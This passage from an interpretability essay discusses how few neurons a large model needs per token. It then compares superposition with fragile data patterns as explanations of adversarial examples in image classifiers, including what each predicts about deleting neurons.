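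Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a test of sufficiency in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. In each pass through the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they deleted the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so the remaining 7.8% were nearly enough to preserve the model's performance. But the strongest activations differ from word to word, so the result doesn't help identify a fixed list of neurons to delete.

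The absolute number of neurons needed is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, counting a shared expert that they had left intact raised the share from 7.8% to 12%.

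If neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, a researcher can more easily check what deleting one will remove, and the deletion is less likely to damage something unrelated. This makes selective repair more plausible, though a fault may still depend on many neurons.

### Two explanations of adversarial examples

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also proposes superposition as a reason why slight changes to an image can fool a network. When directions overlap, changing one feature slightly alters the readings of others, and an attacker can make many of these errors add up. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.05, and the attacker can change each of them by 0.01. Together, these changes alter the "dog" reading by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5. Without overlaps, the attacker could alter it by only 0.01. In the paper's small experimental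 networks, vulnerability to such attacks rose and fell with the amount of superposition.

The main rival explanation is that adversarial examples arise from the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the right class but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy tends to use them because they improve its predictions. Ilyas and Mądry later helped to develop COAR.

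Their key experiment used altered images as training data:

1. Take ordinary training images and alter each one slightly so that a network assigns it to a different class.
2. Label each image with that new class, so that a picture that plainly shows a dog might have the label "cat".
3. Train a new network on these images only.
4. Test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In the last step, the new network did much better than chance, which it should not have done if the alterations had been meaningless noise. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples result only from interference inside one particular network.

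The two explanations make different predictions about deletion.

| | Superposition | Fragile patterns in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vulnerability is | Spread over many overlapping features | In the neurons that detect fragile patterns, whether few or many |
| A fresh attack after deletion | Works through the overlaps that remain | Works less well if the deletion removed most of the fragile patterns |
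| Clean accuracy | Need not fall when robustness rises | Falls when robustness rises, because the patterns were useful |
| Attacks computed on other networks | Change little, unless those networks have the same overlaps | Work less well, because other networks use the same patterns |

Neither explanation gives much reason to expect that deleting a few neurons will make a network robust without making it less accurate. Ghorbani and Zou's results fit the second column better, because clean accuracy fell and attacks from other architectures became less successful. But general damage could have caused both, and there is no result for a fresh attack, which would help to decide between the explanations. Suri and Evans' result fits the first column better, since deleting the most sensitive features made their network less accurate and no more robust. However, their score did not measure whether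 a feature was fragile, so they may have deleted the wrong ones. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as expected under the second explanation. Both explanations could be partly right, because a network could represent fragile patterns in overlapping directions.

Cammarata's retrained networks would be a good test of whether superposition causes most of the vulnerability. If it does, the improved InceptionV1 should be harder to fool than the original, and smaller versions of it should be easier to fool. If the fragile patterns are in the photographs, less mixed neurons should make little difference. Even if the improved network were no harder to fool, superposition could still play a part, because an overlap of 0.05 is too weak to make a neuron look mixed, but an attacker could exploit a thousand of them together.
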